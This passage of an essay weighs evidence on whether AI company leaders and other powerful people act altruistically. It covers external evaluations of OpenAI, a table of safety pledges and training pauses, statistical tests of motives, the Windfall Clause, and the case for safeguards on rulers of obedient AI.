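- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests.
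- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, points out that OpenAI itself called the scope narrower than METR had proposed.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

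OpenAI had also recently fired three employees who worked on safety. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. The company says all three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way the firings may discourage other employees from talking.

The terms still give OpenAI less control than critics sometimes suggest. Apollo may publish findings that OpenAI dislikes and say publicly what it couldn't check. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible evaluators, but concludes that the company has not kept Altman's pledge.

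Scrutiny can establish what a company does more easily than why it does it. If scrutiny works, companies will behave well more often, but, as with Brazil's mayors, their good conduct will be weaker evidence about their motives. A company's agreement to be scrutinized is better evidence, especially if it can't easily withdraw when the findings are bad. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

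### The cases side by side

In the table, "exposure" means the public disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026.

| Step | Date | Cost to the company | Did it act alone? | Could outsiders verify it? | Before or after exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises to step aside for a safer rival | 2018 | None unless triggered | Yes | Only the wording | Before |
| Anthropic promises to pause if safety falls behind | 2023 | None unless triggered | Yes | Partly | Before |
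| Anthropic adds weapons protections | May 2025 | Moderate | Yes | Partly | Before |
| OpenAI removes the profit cap | October 2025 | None, since it made raising money easier | Yes | Yes | Before |
| Anthropic's founders pledge 80% of their wealth | By January 2026 | Large for the founders, if they keep it | Founders together | Not until they give | Before |
| Anthropic drops the pause pledge | February 2026 | Criticism, but more freedom to compete | Yes, citing rivals | Yes | Before |
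| Four companies give METR access | Early 2026 | Small | No | Yes, METR reported on it | Before |
| OpenAI pauses some training | August 2026 | Two weeks, with longer delays to some work | Yes | Hardly | After |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | August 2026 | Several weeks of some training | Yes | Hardly | After |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models | September 2026 | 11 days | Yes | Hardly | After |
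| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | Lost or delayed sales | Yes | The missing release, but not the reason | After |
| Companies sign the White House accord | September 2026 | Little, since it is voluntary | No | Only if they admit auditors | After |
| Anthropic admits METR | October 2026 | Staff time and some secrecy | It committed first | Yes, if METR keeps its access | After |
| OpenAI admits four evaluators | November 2026 | Less, because access is narrower | It followed Anthropic | Partly | After |

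Every halt to training came after exposure. This could be because the companies were responding to embarrassment and legal risk, or because well-meaning people had underestimated a danger until it became obvious.

The companies' promises are better evidence because they were meant to hold even when the companies had a lot to lose by holding back. OpenAI abolished its profit cap and left its promise to step aside out of its new principles. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause while rivals were close behind and before it had ever had to pause. Critics say the companies kept their promises only while doing so was easy. Anthropic partly agrees, saying that it could manage the early protections but might be unable to provide the later ones alone.

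The companies can fairly answer that they made these promises when they expected governments to act and expected fewer rivals. A leader who pledged to pause because it would make people safer has no reason to do so if she now believes it would let someone more reckless take the lead. On this reading, she still cares about others as much as she did when she made the pledge. But she would have strong reason to want a binding rule that applied to her rivals too, and to accept it even if it meant losing the lead.

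The companies may also be spending more on safety than ever while becoming less willing to stop. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an amount Anthropic could not have considered when it was founded. Similarly, the Spanish students who promised a smaller share of a larger prize gave more euros. The extra money is welcome to anyone a dangerous model might harm, but it doesn't replace a company's willingness to stop when its safety work isn't finished.

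## How to test the expectation

The AI companies' record is hard to interpret partly because nobody wrote down in advance what altruistic leaders would do that selfish ones wouldn't. When a company pauses its training, an optimist can attribute the decision to altruism and a sceptic to legal advice. If both had predicted the company's behaviour six months earlier, at least one of them might have been proved wrong.

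A useful prediction is one that could prove false and that people who doubt powerful actors will be altruistic wouldn't also make. Most predictions of good conduct fail the second requirement. As Forethought points out, people who act on unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to cooperate or trade with others, so selfish people also have reason to behave decently today.

### Predictions that could fail

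The table applies this to mechanisms that might make powerful people more or less altruistic. The last column lists observations that people often cite, but supporters and critics of each mechanism both expect them, so they aren't evidence for either side.

| Mechanism | Would support it | Would count against it | Both sides expect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The very rich run out of private wants | Founders give away most of each new billion and let others decide how to spend it | The share of new wealth they give stays flat as their fortunes grow tenfold | They give more dollars as they get richer |
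| People behave better when others have more to gain | At the same cost to themselves, leaders act more often when more lives depend on it | They act as often for ten people as for ten thousand | They help when helping is free and popular |
| Power corrupts | People who did good in secret stop after narrowly winning office, while narrow losers carry on | Winners and losers go on behaving alike in secret | Leaders behave worse than ordinary people |
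| Power reveals character | Secret conduct before office predicts conduct once nobody can punish it | Secret conduct beforehand predicts nothing | Some leaders break their promises after winning |
| Secure power improves people | Leaders who draw longer terms by lot become kinder to people who can do nothing for them | They treat such people the same or worse | Frightened rulers are cruel to their rivals |
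| Ruthless people win power | Those who won promotion were already less honest than those who competed and lost | They were equally honest or more so | Some terrible people reach the top |
| Rulers treat people well because they need them | Schools decline in regions where machines have replaced the workers | Schools stay good after a region stops paying taxes and could no longer rebel | A ruler repairs the road to her most profitable mine |
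| Reflection makes people more altruistic | People whom researchers assign at random to months of open-ended reflection give more in secret years later | Their opinions change but their conduct doesn't | They get better at justifying what they do |
| Rivalry holds altruism back | A company with a long lead slows down at its own expense | It keeps racing with no rival near | A company near the front calls on everyone to slow down |

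The observation people cite most often is probably that leaders behave worse than ordinary people, but we can't tell from it whether power corrupts, power reveals character, or ruthless people win power.

Anyone running such a test should also decide beforehand how large a difference would count. Otherwise, if founders gave away 12% of each new billion instead of 10%, people could call the difference an increase or noise depending on whether they already believed in satiation.

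### Comparing watched and unwatched conduct

Anonymity experiments compare people's conduct with and without an observer, but only for small sums. Benjamin Olken (2007) made a similar comparison with public money in *Monitoring Corruption*. More than 600 Indonesian villages were about to build roads with government funds. He told the people in charge in randomly chosen villages that auditors would certainly check their project, while the other villages faced about a 4% chance. Engineers later dug samples from the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what each village claimed to have spent. The certainty of an audit reduced the share of spending that was missing by about eight percentage points.

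That difference measures how much officials respond to being watched. We should look for evidence of their motives in what they did when they thought nobody would check. Suppose two ministers each lose 5% of their budget to theft under audit. Without an audit, the first loses 6% and the second 30%. Anyone who saw only the audited accounts would rate them equally, but we have much better reason to trust the first with money that nobody else can trace.

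Heads of government rarely act without witnesses, and an official who discovers one hidden check will suspect others. Historians can sometimes compare a leader's public conduct with minutes and letters that the leader expected to stay secret. But leaders destroy papers, and they are most likely to destroy the ones that would be most useful for this comparison.

### Following people into power

When a candidate wins by a handful of votes, the result is almost random, so narrow winners and narrow losers are alike on average, except that only the winners hold office. Andrew Eggers and Jens Hainmueller (2009) used this comparison in *MPs for Sale?* to study how much British politicians gained from sitting in Parliament. Conservatives who narrowly won a seat died with almost twice the wealth of those who narrowly lost, largely because office brought them well-paid outside work. Labour winners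 died no richer than Labour losers.

People can get richer in office without caring less about others, so a better test would measure the same people's altruism before and after the election. Suppose narrow winners and narrow losers both gave 3% of their income to charity beforehand, and that five years later the winners give 4% and the losers 5%. Office then seems to have reduced the winners' giving by one percentage point, because their giving rose by one point while the losers' rose by two. A study that followed only the winners would wrongly suggest that office had made them more generous. Ideally the gifts would be anonymous, because winning office also gives people more reason to be seen giving.

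Lottery windfalls allow the same calculation for wealth. If private wants ran out at $10 million and concern for others never faded, someone who won $100 million would give away about $90 million. If such winners typically gave $5 million, that would be strong evidence against this version of the satiation argument, though founders may well behave differently from lottery winners.

When Argentina returned to democracy in 1983, its new deputies drew lots for terms of two or four years, so chance decided how secure each was in office. In *Term Length and the Effort of Politicians* (2011), Ernesto Dal Bó and Martín Rossi found that legislators with longer terms worked harder by several measures of output, and a similar draw in the Senate gave similar results. This is mildly encouraging for Herd's view that security improves people. However, a selfish legislator would also work harder if she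 expected to still be in office to benefit from the results, just as Olson's bandit looks after farmers he can tax again next year. To support Herd, researchers would need to find that longer terms also made legislators kinder to people who could never do anything for them in return.

### Changing the price of helping

In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, says the real test of Anthropic's mission will come if public benefit "becomes costly". One choice that involves a sacrifice gives some evidence of a person's concern for others, but a series of choices involving sacrifices of different sizes can measure how strong that concern is.

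Suppose a company head pays $10 million for a precaution that spares strangers $200 million of harm. If she gets nothing else from it, she must value a stranger's dollar at more than five cents of her own money. If she then refuses a similar precaution that would cost $30 million, she must value it at less than 15 cents. The two choices put k, the weight she gives to other people's money, between 0.05 and 0.15.

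If she is then offered a precaution that costs $30 million and spares strangers $600 million, she should accept, because each dollar she spends does as much good as in the first case. If she refuses, either her concern fades as the sums grow or she had another reason for the first choice, such as good publicity. Most people's choices in the laboratory are consistent enough to measure this way. In *Giving According to GARP* (2002), James Andreoni and John Miller varied the price of giving in dictator games and found that over 98% of participants chose as if they had consistent preferences.

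Researchers can't set the price of giving for billionaires in this way, but tax laws sometimes change it. The American tax reform of 1986 cut the top income tax rate from 50% to 28%. A top-rate donor who deducted her gifts paid 50 cents for each dollar a charity received before the cut and 72 cents after it. How sharply she reduces her giving depends on how much she wants to give, but it doesn't show why she wants to, since someone who mainly wants her name on a hospital also responds to the price.

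### Scoring forecasts about named people

Anyone who claims to know a leader's character can predict what she will do and let others check. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

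Suppose two people forecast whether ten leaders will each keep a specific costly promise. An admirer gives each leader a 90% chance of keeping it, and a sceptic gives each a 60% chance. Seven leaders keep their promises.

- The admirer scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.25, no better than someone who had never heard of these people.
- The sceptic scores (7 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.22.

Ten questions are too few to settle the matter. If each promise had a 90% chance of being kept, three or more leaders would break theirs about 7% of the time. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock (2005) scored the forecasts of 284 experts over roughly two decades. On average they did worse than simple statistical rules, so confident experts whose forecasts haven't been scored deserve some suspicion.

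The questions also have to be precise. Experts told Boston 25 News that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, so "Will Anthropic benefit humanity?" is useless as a forecasting question. A better one is "Will Anthropic have given at least $5 billion to organisations it doesn't control by the end of 2029?" Forecasters should also state how likely they think the gift would be if Anthropic's leaders were altruistic, and how likely if they were selfish. If they answer 80% and 70%, the outcome will be very weak evidence about motives, however accurate their forecasts are.

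### Asking for a commitment now

An actor who expects to give money away later should be willing to make a binding promise to do so now, since she would lose only some flexibility. An actor who secretly expects to keep the money could lose everything she pledges.

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) designed such a promise for AI companies in *The Windfall Clause*. A company that signed would have to donate part of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. In a longer report published by the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where they worked, signing is voluntary but binding. The amount owed is calculated in brackets, like income tax, based on profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The table uses their example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces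 $268 trillion.

| Part of the company's profits | Size | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of gross world product | $268 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24 billion |
| Above 1% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | $5,000 billion | 9.8% on average | $488 billion |

A 50% rate applies to profits above 10% of gross world product, so the owners still keep half of each additional dollar. Anyone who believes she would give away nearly everything once she was rich enough should find it easy to promise a tenth.

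The promise also costs little today, because a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a company has a 1% chance of earning these profits and would then owe the same $488 billion every year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost today at $649 million. A direct calculation from the same assumptions gives roughly $1 billion, so the figure is only a rough guide. They compare their estimate with the $414 million that the drug company Gilead donated in 2015, but that was a single year's giving, whereas their estimate is the clause's total cost for all time.

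A low expected cost makes companies more likely to sign the clause, but it also makes signing weaker evidence of altruism. Suppose signing would bring a company $1 billion worth of goodwill and oblige it to give away $500 billion if it received a windfall. A completely selfish company would sign if the chance of a windfall were below 0.2%, because the expected cost would be less than the value of the goodwill. At a 10% chance, the expected cost would be $50 billion, and only a company that expected to give the money away anyway would find the clause cheap. O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign before any of them has a serious prospect of a windfall, which is a sensible way to get signatures. But a company's decision to sign, or its refusal to weaken the clause, is better evidence of its motives once a windfall looks plausible.

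An altruist who fears that power might change her has another reason to sign. If there is a 10% chance of the windfall and a 20% chance that she or her successor would then keep the money, binding the company now secures an expected $10 billion for other people.

### Innocent reasons to refuse

Refusing to sign the clause is weaker evidence against altruism than it may seem, because an altruistic leader could also refuse. She may worry that investors will prefer rivals who haven't signed, and that a less scrupulous company will therefore win. She may not trust whoever would distribute the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues treat the choice of distributor as an open problem. Or she may think governments should tax the windfall instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and suggest that the clause could excuse companies if the combined burden of taxes and the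 clause became too large.

Directors can also cite their legal duty to act in the company's interests, but in American law this excuse is weaker than it sounds. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that courts give managers a lot of freedom over donations and judge a decision by what it seemed likely to cost at the time. They compare the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when an early valuation put the company at only $100 million. Zuckerberg eventually made over $5.3 billion from them before tax, but this didn't make the original grant excessive. The same reasoning implies that the excuse gets stronger with time, because a clause that was cheap to sign in 2019 could have an enormous expected cost by the time a company is close to a windfall.

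Suppose innocent reasons for refusing are so common that only half of altruistic leaders would sign, and 10% of other leaders would too. By Bayes' rule, a signature raises a 30% estimate that a leader is altruistic to 68%, while a refusal lowers it only to 19%. An observer can learn more by offering versions that remove the objections one at a time. If a leader worries about competition, she could sign a version that takes effect only once her main rivals have signed. If she distrusts the distributor, she could help choose an independent one, and if her lawyers object, she could pledge her own shares. A leader who turns down every version leaves fewer innocent explanations for her refusal.

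Anthropic offered a real example in October 2026, as it prepared to go public. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that, beyond the initial 5%, the fund would receive another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above an undisclosed baseline. Anthropic says this structure increases the stake as the company grows, which is close to what someone who believes in satiation would want to promise.

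The terms are much looser than those of the Windfall Clause. The additional shares are at the board's discretion, so the company hasn't committed to increasing the fund's stake as its value rises. It is also unclear how fast the stake would grow. If the company became ten times as valuable, the fund would end up with 15% of the shares if each 50% rise were measured from the previous step, or 41% if each were measured from the baseline.

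Anthropic will also own the fund, through a limited liability company. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* explains that limited liability companies, unlike foundations, don't have to pay out at least 5% a year, and that they disclose less. They can also do things a charity can't, such as paying individuals directly, so there may be good reasons for the choice. But Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, called the announcement "more of an intention to do things in the future" than an act now. Handing the shares to people Anthropic couldn't overrule would be a much better test of its motive.

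### What thirty good leaders would prove

Following 30 leaders through their time in power and finding no abuse would not establish that abuse is very rare. If each leader independently had a 10% chance of abusing power, all 30 would still behave well about 4% of the time, because 0.9^30 is about 0.042.

To find the highest rate that the record doesn't rule out, call the rate p and ask when a clean record from n leaders would have only a 5% chance:

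(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p the answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983), James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand recommended it to doctors for treatments that had not yet harmed any patient. With 30 leaders the upper bound is about 10%, so a perfect record would just about exclude the top of Herd's range of 1–10% for a truly horrible ruler. But it would be only weak evidence that the rate is 1% rather than 3%, because a perfect record is less than twice as likely at 1%.

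Lowering the bound to 1% would require about 300 leaders, more than there are countries. The rule also assumes that the 30 cases are independent and that observers notice every abuse. If observers notice only half of all abuses, the bound rises to about 19%. If the 30 leaders come from six countries whose courts and newspapers restrained all of them, the sample is closer to six cases than to 30, and six cases without an observed abuse can't rule out a rate of 39%.

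A single serious abuse among 30 cases would also be hard to interpret. It would prove that such abuse happens, but it would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 17%.

### From insecure power to secure power

Even a sample of 3,000 leaders would not include one with lasting secure power. Every ruler so far has needed other people, had someone to fear, and expected to die. Researchers who want to predict how a ruler with an obedient AI would behave must therefore extrapolate from people who were less secure than that ruler would be.

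Suppose researchers sort leaders by their yearly risk of losing power and find that 5% of those with a 30% risk abuse their power, compared with 6% at a 20% risk and 7% at a 10% risk. A straight line through these points predicts that 8% would abuse their power if they had no risk of losing it.

But suppose also that another third of all leaders would abuse their power if they were completely safe, and that even a 1% risk of losing it would deter them. These leaders would behave well in all three groups, so the data would look the same, but with no risk, 41% of leaders would abuse their power instead of 8%. More data from leaders with risks of 10% or more would make the line more precise but wouldn't help anyone decide between the two predictions.

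A reliable extrapolation would need observations of actors much closer to complete security, and a tested explanation of why conduct changes as risk falls. It would also have to separate the effects of conditions that have always occurred together. The ruler with the obedient AI would lose her fear of rivals, her need for workers and perhaps her expectation of death at once, and each loss could change her conduct in a different direction.

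Ordinary people may come closest to secure power with their pets and small children. Herd cites the good care most people give them as a reassuring sign. Dogs and babies can't remove their keepers, and owners keep feeding dogs that do no work. But people choose to have pets, grow fond of them and live with them every day, and the law forbids the worst cruelty. Many of the same households buy meat from factory farms, where the animals are just as helpless but out of sight. A ruler's subjects could resemble either group, so one possible test is to measure how a leader treats powerless people she never meets.

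### How much confidence is enough

People can't wait for certainty, since they have to decide who controls powerful AI and under what rules before anyone has held such power. The useful comparison is between the losses they should expect with safeguards and without them. Suppose a ruler has a probability p of abusing her power, which would do harm L. Safeguards reduce the probability to q, but cost C in money, delay and good things a decent ruler would have done faster alone. They are worth having if

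(p − q) × L > C

Suppose abuse would do 100 units of harm, and safeguards would halve its probability but do 1 unit of harm themselves. The safeguards would then prevent more harm than they do if p, the probability of abuse without them, is above 2%. By the rule of three, people would need to observe about 150 comparable leaders, none of whom abused their power, to be 95% confident that p is below 2%. If the harm from abuse were ten times as large because it was irreversible, the threshold would fall to 0.2% and they would need about 1,500 leaders.

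So people can think a leader is almost certainly decent and still reasonably refuse to rely on that decency. Someone who is 95% sure that a founder would treat everybody well should usually be happy to invest in her company, because the most they can lose is their investment. But 95% is far too low for giving her permanent control of everyone's lives, unless every safeguard would be ruinous or the alternatives were worse. Herd, who expects rivals with obedient AIs to destroy each other, would say the alternatives often are worse.

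### Hume's knaves and the price of distrust

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued for safeguards whatever people are like. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* he endorsed the maxim that, in designing a constitution, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". He didn't think every man was a knave, and remarked that it seemed strange for a maxim to be true in politics and false in fact. He explained this partly by arguing that people are more honest alone than in groups. A politician cares about his reputation, but his own party will approve of whatever serves it, so he soon learns to ignore everyone else's complaints.

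Expected losses support Hume as long as safeguards don't make good people behave worse. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, 2006) found that safeguards can have this effect. One player received 120 points and could give up any number of them, and a second player received two points for each one given up. Before the first player chose, the second could either require a small minimum or leave the first free. Most people gave less when the second player required a minimum. Those who reacted badly said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

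The effect may be smaller than this experiment suggests. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated it four times with 476 people and mostly found much weaker reactions. But even a modest effect could matter if most rulers are decent, because distrust would then offend many rulers to restrain a few. The table repeats the earlier example and adds a second version, in which safeguards also do 3 units of harm whenever they restrain a ruler who would have behaved well without them.

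| Probability of abuse without safeguards | Expected loss without safeguards | With safeguards | With safeguards that also weaken goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 5 | 3.5 | 6.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 8.7 |
| 30% | 30 | 16 | 18.1 |

With these invented figures, the damage to goodwill raises the break-even point from 2% to about 7.5%. That increase would justify trusting a leader in cases where Hume's maxim alone would not. It matters much less when abuse could do irreversible harm. If L were 1,000, the break-even point would still be below 1%.

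The form of the safeguard probably matters too. In the experiment, one person chose to impose a minimum on another who had done nothing wrong, and the minimum replaced generosity that most people would have shown anyway. If people adopt a rule for an office before they know who will hold it, the rule isn't a judgment of that person. Most presidents don't seem to take term limits as an insult. A ban on imprisoning opponents also leaves a kind ruler free to be as generous as she likes.

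Hume assumed that somebody could enforce the constitution against a knave, but that would be impossible against a ruler whose AI already obeyed only her. People would therefore have to build safeguards into the AI, or into the rules for gaining control of it, before they knew what sort of ruler they had.
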